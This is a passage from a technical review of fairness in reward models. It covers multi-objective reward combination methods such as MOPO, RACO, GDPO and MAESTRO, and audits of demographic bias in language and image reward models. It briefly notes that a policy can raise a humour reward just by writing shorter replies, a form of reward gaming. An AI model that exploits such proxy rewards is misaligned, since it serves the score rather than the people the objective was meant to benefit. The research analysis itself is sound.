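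Researchers will soon be unable to repeat the check because Perspective API's last day of service is December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) discusses the loss of this shared measurement tool.

Reddy and colleagues also ran a better check, replacing the reward model with an existing one trained on human annotations. With that scorer, GRPO reached almost the same BBQ accuracy (31.0% against 31.2%) and a higher TruthfulQA score, but reduced toxicity less. They conclude that AI labels work as well as human ones without circularity. The result shows that AI labels can produce a useful training signal, but not that the two scorers agree about what is biased, because the benchmarks mostly measure toxicity.

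### Whose idea of fairness the scorer learns

Several people and models shape these labels. BBQ's creators chose which stereotypes to include, mostly American ones. The researchers wrote the instructions, and the labelling models interpreted them as their own developers had trained them to. The people whom the stereotypes concern had no direct say. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. AI labellers can extend the designers' judgement, and can perhaps provide evidence about what a community finds offensive if somebody checks it, but they can't represent the population.

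Writing the instructions can settle a moral question without anyone discussing it. Black defendants in the COMPAS data did reoffend more often than white ones, so a chain that cites a difference in rates may be stating a fact about the data. The instructions given to GPT-4o-mini count any assumption based on group membership as bias, even if it is accurate. Many people would agree that race shouldn't affect a risk score, but the same instructions also cover age, and the FRM gave 0.90 to a step that used a defendant's youth to argue for low risk. No one specified any distinction the FRM may draw between race and age.

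The scorer can also favor one side of other disputed questions. One Civil Comments example is a probably sarcastic remark about how hard life is for white heterosexual men in America. FRM gave a score of 0.94 to a chain in favor of keeping the comment on grounds of free expression, and 0.78 to one in favor of removing it to protect marginalized groups. At a temperature of 0.2, the first chain gets 2.2 times the weight of the second. Hall and colleagues consider the first chain neutral, but a moderator with different priorities could call the second fairer.

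When asked to fill a blank with "he/she", BiasGRPO's policy wrote "the activist" instead. Reddy and colleagues defend this as inclusive, but others might see it as a failure to follow a simple instruction.

Reddy and colleagues use several labelling models, which reduces the effect of each model's individual biases but not of the biases they share. The risk of shared bias is greatest when a model judges its own responses. *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (2026) compares training models on their own judgements with training them on a consensus reward, which measures how well each response agrees with other samples. On a Japanese version of BBQ, self-judgement raised Mistral's accuracy only from 26.8% to 27.4%, while the consensus reward raised it to 34.4%. The difference was smaller for Llama, which reached 46.0% with self-judgement and 49.0% with the consensus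 reward. The paper suggests that a judge can inherit the biases of the model being trained, though the consensus reward may simply be a better training signal in general.

Developers can limit a labelling model's discretion by giving it more explicit criteria. *BiasGuard* (2025), a tool for detecting bias, has a stronger model reason through written fairness specifications and checks that model's conclusions against existing labels. This makes the standard easier to inspect and dispute, but somebody still has to write the specifications and supply the labels. Human labels wouldn't remove the disagreement either. Even three co-authors following the same instructions reached an agreement (kappa) of only 0.61.

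## Separate rewards for separate objectives, and ways to combine them

A bias detector is rarely a sufficient reward by itself, because a response can be free of stereotypes and still be useless. Many developers therefore use a decomposed reward model, which scores several objectives separately, such as helpfulness and fairness, and then combines the scores.

Separate scores let a developer see how much each objective counts and change the balance without collecting new comparisons. But somebody has to choose a rule for combining them. Research on such rules has mostly studied helpfulness, harmlessness, humour, accuracy and length, so applying its results to fairness takes care.

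### How to build a decomposed reward model

The most direct design is to train one reward model per objective. In *Preference Orchestrator*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained four such models on UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts with separate annotations for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. A developer can replace one of the models without changing the others, but has to run all of them on every response.

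A single network with several output heads takes less compute than separate reward models. Each head is a small final layer that turns the same internal representation into a score. ArmoRM, a reward model from 2024, had 19 heads for qualities such as honesty, safety and verbosity. A small extra network weighted the scores according to the prompt.

A designer can also look for the objectives in ordinary comparisons, without labels for each one. The network represents every response as a long list of numbers, and the designer subtracts the rejected response's list from the chosen one's. Principal component analysis then finds the directions in which these differences vary most, and each direction becomes a score. A direction may not correspond to a quality with a name. If few comparisons depend on fairness, the leading directions probably won't isolate it.

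Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *MAVIS*, use separate models while the language model is still writing. They train a small value model for each objective, which predicts the reward a response will eventually earn from the part written so far. For training data, they complete the same unfinished response in several ways and average the rewards of the completions. When the system writes a response, it takes the most probable next tokens, multiplies each one's probability by

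exp((w₁ · V₁ + w₂ · V₂ + …) / β)

and rescales the results to sum to one. Here V₁ and V₂ are the value models' predictions for that token and w₁ and w₂ are the weights.

Suppose a chatbot has written "Your daughter could become a" and assigns equal probability to "nurse" and "doctor" as the next word. The helpfulness model scores both words equally, while the fairness model scores "nurse" 0.2 and "doctor" 0.8. With β = 0.1, a fairness weight of 0.5 raises the probability of "doctor" to 95%, and a weight of 0.1 raises it to 65%. The language model never changes, and adding an objective requires only one new value model.

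### Whether the scores measure different things

A score doesn't necessarily measure what its name suggests. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, use a humour classifier as one of their rewards and acknowledge that it scores brief, casual replies higher than long ones. A policy can therefore increase its humour reward just by writing shorter replies.

When scores overlap, whatever they share gets more weight than the developer intended. Suppose a developer gives equal weight to helpfulness, honesty and fairness, but the first two scores both mostly reflect length. Length then has about two thirds of the influence and fairness one third. Many of ArmoRM's scores rose with verbosity, so the model subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score to correct for this.

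Scores can also be nearly independent, as Lee and colleagues found for the two reward models in their summarization task, one for summary quality and one for faithfulness to the original post. The objectives then conflict little, so a more sophisticated combination rule would help little. By contrast, *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared human judgements of summary quality with a preference for the shorter summary, and found that the two disagreed on 60% of 92,858 pairs.

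A useful check is to score the same responses with reward models not used in training. When Lee and colleagues did this for harmlessness and helpfulness, their own method still outperformed its rivals. But Rewards-in-Context, a rival method that fine-tunes a model on prompts labelled with target scores, did much worse than before. Lee and colleagues suggest that it had fitted the particular reward models used in training rather than the objectives those models were meant to measure.

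A fairness score rates one response at a time, whereas demographic parity and equalized odds compare many. The score therefore cannot detect the unfairness of a policy that always suggests nursing for daughters and medicine for sons, because either suggestion can be unobjectionable on its own.

### What a weighted sum can't select

The usual combination rule is the weighted sum, R = w₁ · r₁ + w₂ · r₂ + …, with weights that add up to 1. The standard objection to it is that some reasonable compromises never win, whatever the weights. Suppose a chatbot can give one of three responses to a request for career advice:

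| Response | Helpfulness | Fairness | Weighted sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed but stereotyped | 1 | 0 | w | 0 |
| Fair but useless | 0 | 1 | 1 − w | 0 |
| Compromise | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so one of the extreme responses always beats the compromise. The compromise scores highest under the minimum, R = min(r₁, r₂).

However, a policy that randomly gives each extreme response half the time has average scores of (0.5, 0.5), which beats the compromise on both objectives. A designer who cares only about averages therefore has no reason to want the compromise, and the objection fails. If the compromise scored (0.55, 0.55) instead, it would beat the random policy, and a weighted sum with equal weights would select it.

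The average score is often the wrong measure. If 1,000 parents ask for advice, the coin toss gives about 500 of them stereotyped advice and 500 useless advice. Nobody receives a response that scores 0.5 on both objectives. Randomizing makes sense when the same person receives many responses and the good ones make up for the bad, as with song recommendations. It doesn't help someone who asks once and acts on the answer. The average can also hide unequal treatment. If sons and daughters were equally common, a policy that gave every son the detailed response and every daughter the useless one would also average (0.5, 0.5).

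A designer can therefore maximize either E[min(r₁, r₂)], the average of each response's lower score, or min(E[r₁], E[r₂]), the lower of the two average scores. The coin toss scores 0 on the first and 0.5 on the second, while the compromise scores 0.45 on both. Only the first protects a person who receives a single response. MaxMin-RLHF, which applies the minimum to groups of people, uses the second.

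A KL penalty reduces the problem. With equal weights and a starting model that gives the three responses equal probability, the best policy chooses the compromise 23% of the time when β is 0.1 and 0.3% of the time when β is 0.01.

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, illustrate the objection with a toy problem in which the prompt x and the response y are both numbers between 0 and 1. One of their two pairs of rewards is

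r₁ = (x + y)² and r₂ = log((1 + x) / (1 + y))

Raising y improves r₁ and worsens r₂, so for a given prompt every response is on the Pareto frontier. But both rewards are convex in y, so any weighted sum is highest only at y = 0 or y = 1. At x = 0, tossing a coin between these two responses again does better on average than choosing y = 0.5. The coin toss averages (0.5, −0.35), while y = 0.5 scores (0.25, −0.41).

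In their plots, policies trained on weighted sums miss large parts of the frontier, while a method that maximizes r₁ subject to a limit on r₂ comes close to it. The second method has an advantage because it picks responses using the true rewards, whereas the policies had to learn from sampled comparisons. With the other pair of rewards, every point on the frontier can be reached with some weight, so the reason the policies miss parts of it must be the training or the choice of weights.

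### Lower bounds on secondary objectives

A designer may find it easier to name an acceptable level of fairness than a weight. Agnihotri and colleagues' method, MOPO, maximizes one primary objective and sets a lower bound for each of the others:

maximize P(preferred on the primary objective) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

subject to P(preferred on objective k) ≥ bₖ, for every secondary objective k

Each probability is the chance that the policy's response beats one from a fixed comparison policy. If fairness has a bound of 0.6, the policy's response must be fairer in at least 60% of comparisons. Every objective is a probability between 0 and 1, so differences in scale between reward models don't arise. But a slightly less stereotyped response counts as much as a far less stereotyped one if both win equally often.

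MOPO attaches a multiplier λₖ to each bound and raises it while the policy falls short, much as FARO does for gaps between groups. For given multipliers, the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor proportional to

exp((P(preferred on the primary objective) + Σ λₖ · P(preferred on objective k)) / β)

A weighted sum would produce the same result, but here the algorithm finds the weights. MOPO changes what the designer has to specify more than it changes which policies are reachable. Its bounds also apply to averages over responses. If the career-advice example required average fairness of at least 0.45, the best policy would give the stereotyped response 55% of the time and the useless one 45% of the time. Selecting the compromise would require a bound on every response.

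Estimates from limited data may be too optimistic, so MOPO applies the bound to a deliberately low estimate. It reweights the data so that the policy scores as low as possible on the secondary objective, within a set KL divergence. This precaution would suit fairness, for which data are often scarce.

MOPO's method of setting bounds suits fairness less well, because the bounds can fall during training. Agnihotri and colleagues note that suitable values are unknown in practice, so their algorithm periodically resets each bound to a fraction of what a recent version of the policy achieved. Suppose the fraction is 0.9 and the policy wins 60% of fairness comparisons. The next bound is 54%, and if the policy falls to that level, the following bound is 48.6%. A designer who wants a fixed minimum standard would have to turn off these resets.

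Their largest test trained Zephyr-7b-beta, a language model with seven billion parameters, on three objectives. The table gives average normalized rewards. MODPO is a version of DPO based on a weighted sum, and PARM guides generation with one reward model that takes the weights as input.

| Method | Helpfulness | Humour | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF on helpfulness only | 0.76 | −0.42 | −0.23 |
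| RLHF on humour only | −0.81 | 0.53 | −0.40 |
| RLHF on harmlessness only | −0.79 | −0.92 | 0.42 |
| MODPO | 0.04 | −0.09 | 0.08 |
| PARM | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The first three rows are clear evidence that training on one objective can badly damage the others. The evidence for preferring MOPO to PARM is weaker. Agnihotri and colleagues call MOPO's trade-offs the most balanced, but PARM's three scores are closer together, and both methods have a lowest score of 0.17.

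Fairness was not among the objectives. However, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes MOPO, names fairness as a reason to constrain learning systems. Agnihotri also warns that multiplier-based methods often satisfy their constraints only weakly or oscillate around them.

### Updates that try not to harm any objective

Other methods keep the weights but change how the policy learns from them. Each objective has its own loss, whose gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as each network parameter increases. Training moves the parameters against the gradient. When two objectives' gradients conflict, a step based on their weighted sum can improve one objective and damage the other.

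A network with two parameters might have a helpfulness loss gradient of (4, 0) and a fairness loss gradient of (−1, 1). With a weight of 0.5 on each, their weighted sum is (1.5, 0.5). A small step against this sum lowers the helpfulness loss at a rate of 4 · 1.5 = 6 but raises the fairness loss at a rate of 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.

An older technique, the multiple gradient descent algorithm, uses the shortest vector that is a weighted average of the gradients. In the example, this vector is 0.23 times the helpfulness gradient plus 0.77 times the fairness gradient, and it improves both objectives equally. If the vector is zero, no small step can improve every objective at once, and training stops.

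This technique ignores the designer's weights. Chen and colleagues' method, RACO, starts from the weighted sum g₀ and adds a correction:

update = g₀ + c · ‖g₀‖ · (G / ‖G‖)

G is a combination of the gradients that helps the objective currently doing worst. The constant c, between 0 and 1, limits the size of the correction. RACO uses a separate DPO loss for each objective, so it needs no reward models.

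| Update | Direction | Helpfulness gain | Fairness gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | (1.50, 0.50) | 6.0 | −1.0 |
| Shortest vector | (0.15, 0.77) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| RACO, c = 0.4 | (1.05, 0.95) | 4.2 | −0.1 |
| RACO, c = 0.8 | (0.61, 1.39) | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Whether RACO avoids harm therefore depends on c. Chen and colleagues set it to 0.4 for their instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models and to 0.7 or 0.8 for the others. In the example, 0.4 is slightly too small to protect fairness.

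RACO also caps each objective's share of the correction at its weight. In the example, the whole correction comes from the fairness gradient, so the cap makes no difference after rescaling. When the correction mixes both gradients, the cap shifts it towards the objective with the larger weight. Chen and colleagues introduced the cap to respect the user's priorities, and it improved their results most when the weights were very unequal. But a designer who gives fairness a small weight and still wants to protect it would lose some of that protection.

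The RACO paper proves that if training converges, it converges to a point that is both a critical point of the weighted loss and Pareto-critical, meaning that no small change improves every objective. Ordinary training on the weighted loss could stop at the same points, so RACO mainly affects which of them it reaches. A Pareto-critical policy can still be unfair. The detailed but stereotyped response is on the Pareto frontier, and a policy that always gives it can't become fairer without becoming less helpful.

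The main tests of RACO covered summary quality, conciseness, faithfulness, helpfulness and harmlessness, but not fairness. On safety-related prompts, GPT-5.1 compared RACO's responses with those of two rival methods for each of four models, giving eight pairings. With equal weights, RACO's win rate ranged from 47% to 71% and was slightly below half in three pairings. With a helpfulness weight of 0.8, it ranged from 53% to 77%. The percentages all match fractions of 166, which suggests 166 prompts and a standard error of about 4 points, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

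Comparing gradients takes a lot of computation in a network with billions of parameters. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) instead applies the shortest-vector idea to advantages, which are single numbers for how much better a response did than expected. It also sets negative advantages to zero, so the combined advantage for a single response is the smallest one. A response with advantages of 1.2 for helpfulness and 0.3 for fairness counts as 0.3, and one with 1.2 and −0.1 counts as zero. The policy therefore learns neither to repeat nor to avoid a response that is more helpful but less fair than expected.

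### Scores on different scales

Equal weights don't give objectives equal influence unless their scores vary by similar amounts. Suppose helpfulness scores range from 1 to 3 and fairness scores from 0.8 to 0.9. One response scores (3, 0.8) and another (2.8, 0.9). The totals are 3.8 and 3.7, so the first wins, although the second is lower by only a tenth of the helpfulness range and higher by the entire fairness range. Fairness would need 20 times the weight to have the same influence. Using the minimum of the two scores as the reward has the opposite problem, because fairness is always the lower score in this example and helpfulness never counts.

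Normalizing the scores can fix this, but only before they are added. Developers usually apply GRPO to several rewards by adding them first and then normalizing the totals within each group of responses. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalizes each reward separately, adds the results, and then rescales the totals over the whole training batch. The table compares the two orders for four responses to one prompt, leaving out the final rescaling.

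| Helpfulness | Fairness | Advantage, adding first (GRPO) | Advantage, normalizing first (GDPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | −1.05 | −2 |
| 1 | 0.9 | −0.95 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.05 | 2 |

GRPO's advantages depend almost entirely on helpfulness, whereas GDPO gives an unhelpful but fair response as high an advantage as a helpful but less fair one.

Liu, Dong and colleagues emphasize a different benefit: GDPO can distinguish results that GRPO treats alike. Suppose two responses are each graded pass or fail on two tests, and one response fails both. GRPO gives the responses advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the other response passes one test or both. GDPO doubles these advantages when it passes both. The researchers also claim that GDPO preserves information when three responses have equal totals but pass different tests, with scores of (1, 1, 0) on one test and (0,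 0, 1) on the other. With equal weights this is wrong, because the normalized scores are exact opposites and cancel out. If fairness and helpfulness conflict this completely, the model learns nothing from the group under either method.

Normalizing each reward first also magnifies small differences, whatever their cause. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on training AI caregivers, describes this as an advantage for a signal such as safety violations, which varies little but consistently. It does harm when the variation is mostly noise, as with the smallest score differences in BiasGRPO, because GDPO would give that noise as much influence as real differences in helpfulness. The caregiver paper does criticize GDPO for treating safety as just one of five normalized rewards, since the other four can outweigh it.

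Liu, Dong and colleagues tested tool use, mathematics and programming. They mention gender bias as something developers may want rewards to address, but did not test it. In mathematics, they trained DeepSeek-R1-7B to answer correctly within 4,000 tokens. On AIME, a set of competition problems, the original model was right 55.4% of the time and exceeded the limit 85.6% of the time. Training with GRPO changed these figures to 50.2% and 2.1%, and training with GDPO changed them to 53.1% and 0.2%. GDPO did better than GRPO on both objectives, although accuracy fell with both methods.

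Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, because meeting the length target was much easier than answering correctly. A fairness reward could behave the same way if vague answers or refusals score highly, and the weights would then be a poor guide to the balance that training produces.

A conditional reward worked better. The policy earned the length reward only when its answer was also correct, which raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME to 57.7%, with 12.3% of answers over the limit. A designer who wants to put fairness first could similarly reward helpfulness only when the fairness score reaches a threshold t:

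R = helpfulness if fairness ≥ t, and 0 otherwise

With t = 0.4, the three responses in the career-advice example earn 0, 0 and 0.45. The compromise scores highest, and randomizing between the extremes doesn't help because the condition applies to each response individually.

### Who sets the weights

If the developer fixes the weights before training, every change to them requires training a new policy. Lee and colleagues needed 102 GPU hours to train eleven policies, each with a different balance between harmlessness and helpfulness. They also note, citing older work on optimization, that evenly spaced weights don't guarantee evenly spaced results.

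Other systems let the user choose the weights at run time. MAVIS takes them as settings, while Lee and colleagues write them into the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Asked which animals to hunt for fun, their model listed some when helpfulness had full weight. It added advice about local laws and licences when the weights were equal, and refused to answer when harmlessness had full weight.

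The same weights can mean different things in different systems. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses them partly as target scores and penalizes the policy when its average rewards differ from them. If a user asks for 0.8 helpfulness and 0.2 fairness, a policy that scores 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.9 on fairness is penalized for exceeding the fairness target. The paper uses targets because weighted sums followed users' preferences poorly in a simple simulation where an agent either fishes or gathers wood. At nearly every weight, one activity dominated.

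The larger problem with user-set weights is that fairness often protects people other than the user. A user can reasonably decide how much humour they want, but a landlord who asks a chatbot to compare tenants shouldn't be able to set the weight on fairness to zero.

*Preference Orchestrator* predicts the weights from the prompt instead. To create its training targets, each reward model scores a response that annotators preferred, and the formula that gives fairer chains more weight in FRM's vote turns these scores into weights for the objectives. If the response scores 2 for helpfulness and 0.5 for fairness, and the temperature is 1, the weights are 0.82 and 0.18. This method assumes that an objective matters more when the preferred response scores highly on it. That assumption can fail badly for fairness. If annotators preferred a stereotyped answer, its low fairness score trains the system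 to give fairness little weight on similar prompts. The weights also depend on each score's arbitrary zero point. Adding 1 to every fairness score would change the weights in this example to 0.62 and 0.38.

On UltraFeedback, replacing fixed equal weights with predicted weights raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, from 44.2% to 63.5%, and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 44.8% to 50.4%. But equal weights were a weak baseline on Arena-Hard, where training on a single reward reached 55.3%. The four objectives did not include fairness, and both benchmarks measure general quality. Liu, Xu and colleagues also present a theorem stating that predicted weights approach the best possible result as data grow. As printed, the theorem gives only a lower bound on the remaining shortfall, which can't show that the shortfall disappears.

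*Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same authors, trains the weight predictor together with the policy. The predictor learns partly from the reward scores and partly from which weights make good responses easiest for the policy to produce. If fairness is hard to learn, the second influence could reduce the weight on fairness.

Lee and colleagues' method, MAESTRO, leaves the final choice to the user but trains hardest on the weights that the policy handles worst:

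maximize over the policy, minimize over p: E[w₁ · r₁ + w₂ · r₂ + …], with the weights w drawn from p

Here p is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random weights that add up to 1. In each round, the algorithm samples some weights, measures the policy's weighted score under each, and shifts p towards the weights that gave low scores. It then trains the policy on weights drawn from the new p. The update to p uses each response's approximate rank on every objective instead of its raw score, so that a reward with a large scale doesn't dominate.

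The table gives each method's worst weighted score across the tested weights, averaged over five runs. Bone Soups merges separately trained policies, and Panacea trains one policy on weights drawn from a fixed distribution.

| Method | Harmlessness and helpfulness | Humour and helpfulness | Summary quality and faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone Soups | 0.41 | 0.67 | −0.18 |
| Panacea | 0.32 | 0.20 | −0.62 |
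| MAESTRO | 0.76 | 1.08 | −0.28 |

MAESTRO did far better on the first two tasks and took only 9 GPU hours to train for harmlessness and helpfulness. It didn't help on summaries, where the two scores hardly conflict. Lee and colleagues also trained the same policy with three fixed distributions, and the one that worked best for harmlessness and helpfulness was the worst for humour and helpfulness. This supports their case for adapting the distribution during training.

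Again, none of the objectives was fairness. A harmlessness score may penalize some discriminatory text, but the results don't separate this from other kinds of harm. The worst case in MAESTRO is a set of weights, not a group of people, so the method makes the policy better at following unusual requests without protecting anyone from them. A developer could reject fairness weights below some minimum, but GDPO's results with length suggest that this may not guarantee any particular level of fairness. A lower bound on the fairness score itself, or a condition on every response, constrains that level directly.

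## Demographic bias in reward models and how training passes it on

Keeping fairness as a separate reward doesn't remove bias from the other rewards. A helpfulness model may score the same answer differently depending on whether the prompt mentions a man or a woman, and a policy trained on its scores can learn to answer men and women differently. Since 2025, several teams have audited general-purpose reward models for such differences. Their main difficulty is that rewards for different prompts have no common scale, so a gap between two groups' scores isn't always evidence of bias.

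### Comparing scores across prompts

Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, designed an audit for cases where different groups ask different questions. They treated academic disciplines as the groups and collected 2,000 papers in each of eight disciplines from the preprint server arXiv. Each prompt gave a paper's title and asked for an abstract, and the paper's real abstract was the response. Because experts wrote all the abstracts, Song and colleagues reasoned that a fair reward model should give every discipline the same average score.

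All eight reward models tested had statistically significant differences in average score between at least 23 of the 28 pairs of disciplines. But with 16,000 abstracts, even small differences are significant. The published test statistics imply that discipline explained between 3% and 18% of the variation in a model's scores.

Song and colleagues also divided the largest gap between disciplines by each model's average score. The result was 10% and 12% for the two models that ranked highest on RewardBench, and between 40% and 263% for the rest, so they concluded that better reward models are fairer. However, the measure depends on the zero point of each model's scores, which is arbitrary. If two disciplines average 1 and 2, the gap is 67% of the mean. Adding 10 to every score changes none of the model's preferences but reduces the percentage to 9%. One model's result was −112% because its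 average score was negative.

A more basic problem is that every abstract answers a different prompt, while Bradley-Terry training usually compares responses to the same prompt. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt score 2 and 1, which gives a loss of −log σ(1) = 0.31. Adding 5 to every score under that prompt makes them 7 and 6 but doesn't change the loss. If the responses to a second prompt also score 2 and 1, the two prompts' average scores now differ by 5. Training doesn't correct this gap because it has no effect on the loss.

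These constants are unlikely to be random, because a network uses the same weights for all prompts. But annotators' choices don't determine them. The gap between physics and economics could come from such constants, from differences in writing style, or from bias, and the audit can't separate the three.

Comparing responses to different prompts would determine the constants. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory doesn't require both responses to answer the same prompt, and argues that mixing prompts can improve annotation quality. But annotators would have to decide whether a good physics abstract is better than a good economics abstract, and their opinions of the two fields could influence the answer.

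### Audits within a single prompt

Holding the prompt fixed and comparing only the responses is safer. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* does this with two datasets. StereoSet has a stereotyped and an anti-stereotyped continuation for each short text. WinoGender changes only the gender of a pronoun in a sentence that mentions an occupation.

The results only partly support the claim that better reward models are fairer. Across 24 models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to prefer anti-stereotyped text more strongly for race (correlation 0.56) and religion (0.52), but not for gender (−0.37, not significant). The correlations for race and religion came mostly from differences between model families.

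Averages can also hide biases that point in opposite directions. One Skywork model chose the stereotyped continuation in 64% of pairs about gender and 58% about professions, but in 43% about race and 40% about religion. Across all pairs, the figure was 51%, which looks neutral.

Two tests of the same bias can also give different results. ArmoRM scored the female and male versions of WinoGender sentences almost equally, yet it scored the stereotyped continuation higher in 67% of StereoSet's gender pairs. The Skywork model scored the male version higher in 73% of WinoGender pairs, while the Eurus model scored the female version higher in 65%. Adding an explicit instruction to complete the sentence reduced Skywork's figure to 61%, so the size of a measured bias depends partly on how the auditor words the prompt.

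Avoiding stereotypes can also make a reward model worse at judging relevance. Of the five models that the paper analyses in depth, InternLM2-7B had the strongest anti-stereotype preference, and it ranked an irrelevant sentence above a relevant but stereotyped one in 56% of pairs. With the explicit instruction, this fell to 13%.

### Whose opinions score highest

A reward model can also favour some groups' opinions. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gave seven reward models 493 questions from US opinion surveys and scored every answer option. Yang turned the scores for each question into shares that add up to 1, then compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups:

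alignment = average over questions of [1 − W / (N − 1)]

N is the number of answer options. W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far opinion has to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. An alignment of 1 means the two distributions are identical.

The seven models ranked the groups in similar orders, with an average correlation of 0.67. According to Yang, the models' scores were closest to the opinions of people from the American South with less formal education, and further from those of some religious groups and people at the political extremes. Describing a group in the prompt rarely brought the scores closer to that group's opinions.

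The method can give a reward model a high alignment score even when the model has no preference. Suppose a reward model scores three answer options equally, so each gets a one-third share. Its alignment is 0.97 with a group that splits 30%, 40% and 30%, but only 0.65 with a group that splits 80%, 10% and 10%. Divided groups will therefore look well represented by any model with weak preferences. This could explain some of the agreement between models, including the low ranks of people with extreme views. Yang also tested older models, mostly in 2024.

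### Adding "I am a woman" to an answer

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*. They put "I am a woman." in front of one copy of an answer and "I am a man." in front of another, then had a reward model compare the two. An unbiased model would pick each about half the time.

Given two copies of the same answer, a model trained on upvotes from a Reddit legal advice forum picked the one that said its writer was a woman 90% of the time, and picked "I am black." over "I am white." 79% of the time. Adding "I am a woman." to the worse of two different answers reduced the model's accuracy from 79% to 61%, so the effect outweighed the quality of the advice in many cases.

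The training data seem to be the main source of demographic bias. The base models had different preferences before training on Reddit data, but afterwards they all favoured "woman" and "black". Models trained on Anthropic's dataset of machine-written responses scored the copy without any demographic statement highest, and tended to score "white" above "black".

These results concern the apparent identity of the adviser, not of the person asking for advice. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that few chatbots begin an answer with "I am a woman". As a simple remedy, they made three copies of each training comparison, added random identity statements to the answers and kept the original label. This greatly reduced the effect of identity statements on accuracy and hardly changed the model's performance on ordinary answers. Training with statements about race also reduced the effect of statements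 about gender, and vice versa.

### Image reward models

Reward models for image generators rate a picture's quality and how well it fits its prompt. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a developer optimizes pictures for these ratings. The method keeps the prompt and the generator fixed and adjusts the random noise from which the generator builds the picture.

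Optimizing images with PickScore, a reward model trained on people's choices between pictures, raised the share that a classifier flagged as unsafe for work by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Optimizing with two other reward models, HPS and ImageReward, changed people's apparent race, although the prompts mentioned only an occupation. Of the images that initially showed non-white people, 89% appeared to show white people after optimization with HPS and 76% with ImageReward. The test used CLIP, an image encoder, to classify race, and HPS is a fine-tuned version of CLIP, so the two may share errors.

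To look for the cause, Abdel Magid and colleagues scored sets of images that differ mainly in race or gender. HPS and ImageReward ranked white people highest even when the prompt was a negative word such as "dishonest". For occupations, the reward models tended to give higher scores to faces of the gender that makes up most of the US workers in that job. The paper acknowledges that the images also differed in details such as earrings, facial hair and background.

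Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, traced bias through a similar process for video. They found that two datasets of human choices favoured images of white people and were not neutral about gender. Reward models trained on the choices amplified these preferences. When a video generator was trained on the rewards, its portrayal of gender shifted in the direction its reward model favoured.

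Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, argues that audits based on generated images can get both the size and the direction of a bias wrong. Xu lightened or darkened the skin in each picture in small steps, left the other pixels unchanged, and scored all seven versions. On 54 generated faces, the LAION-Aesthetics scorer clearly favoured darker skin, with an asymmetry of −0.211. On 210 real photographs, it slightly favoured lighter skin, with an asymmetry of +0.032.

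On the real photographs, LAION-Aesthetics and PickScore gave the original picture close to the highest score and penalized versions with lighter or darker skin. Changing the lightness of everything except the skin lowered the scores by a similar amount. For these two scorers, most of the effect therefore seems to be a penalty on edited pictures rather than a preference for a skin tone.

The general warning has less support than the main result. Xu compared generated and real faces on three measures for each of four scorers. Only 4 of the 12 comparisons show significant effects in opposite directions. Three of those come from one scorer, HPSv2, and two of its effects are tiny. PickScore's effects were smaller on real faces but never reversed. Xu attributes the misleading results to how the generator renders different skin tones. That explanation fits comparisons between separately generated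 images better than an experiment that edits one image at a time.

Xu also states that the results neither confirm nor refute those of Abdel Magid and colleagues, because making a face lighter or darker does not change its features or hair. The warning is most relevant to Abdel Magid and colleagues' scores for matched images. It weakens their optimization results much less, because those compare pictures generated before and after optimization and so measure the effect on the pictures users would get.

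### One response, two prompts

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) traces bias from a chatbot reward model into a trained policy. It uses counterfactual prompt pairs, which differ only in whether a person is black or white, or female or male, starting with pairs where this shouldn't affect the answer, such as requests for cooking instructions.

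A language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and a newer Skywork reward model scored every response under both versions of the prompt. The analysis covers only responses that needed no wording changes for the other group, so the response text was identical under both prompts.

| | Race: white minus black prompt | Gender: male minus female prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference in reward | +0.243 | +0.236 |
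| White or male prompt scored higher | 69.0% | 73.8% |
| Average difference, responses written for the white or male prompt | +0.331 | +0.379 |
| Average difference, responses written for the black or female prompt | +0.153 | +0.088 |

Identical responses therefore scored higher on average under white and male prompts. Because this compares scores across prompts, the average difference may be one of the per-prompt constants that training leaves undetermined. The difference would matter if a developer kept only responses above a fixed score, but it has no effect on GRPO.

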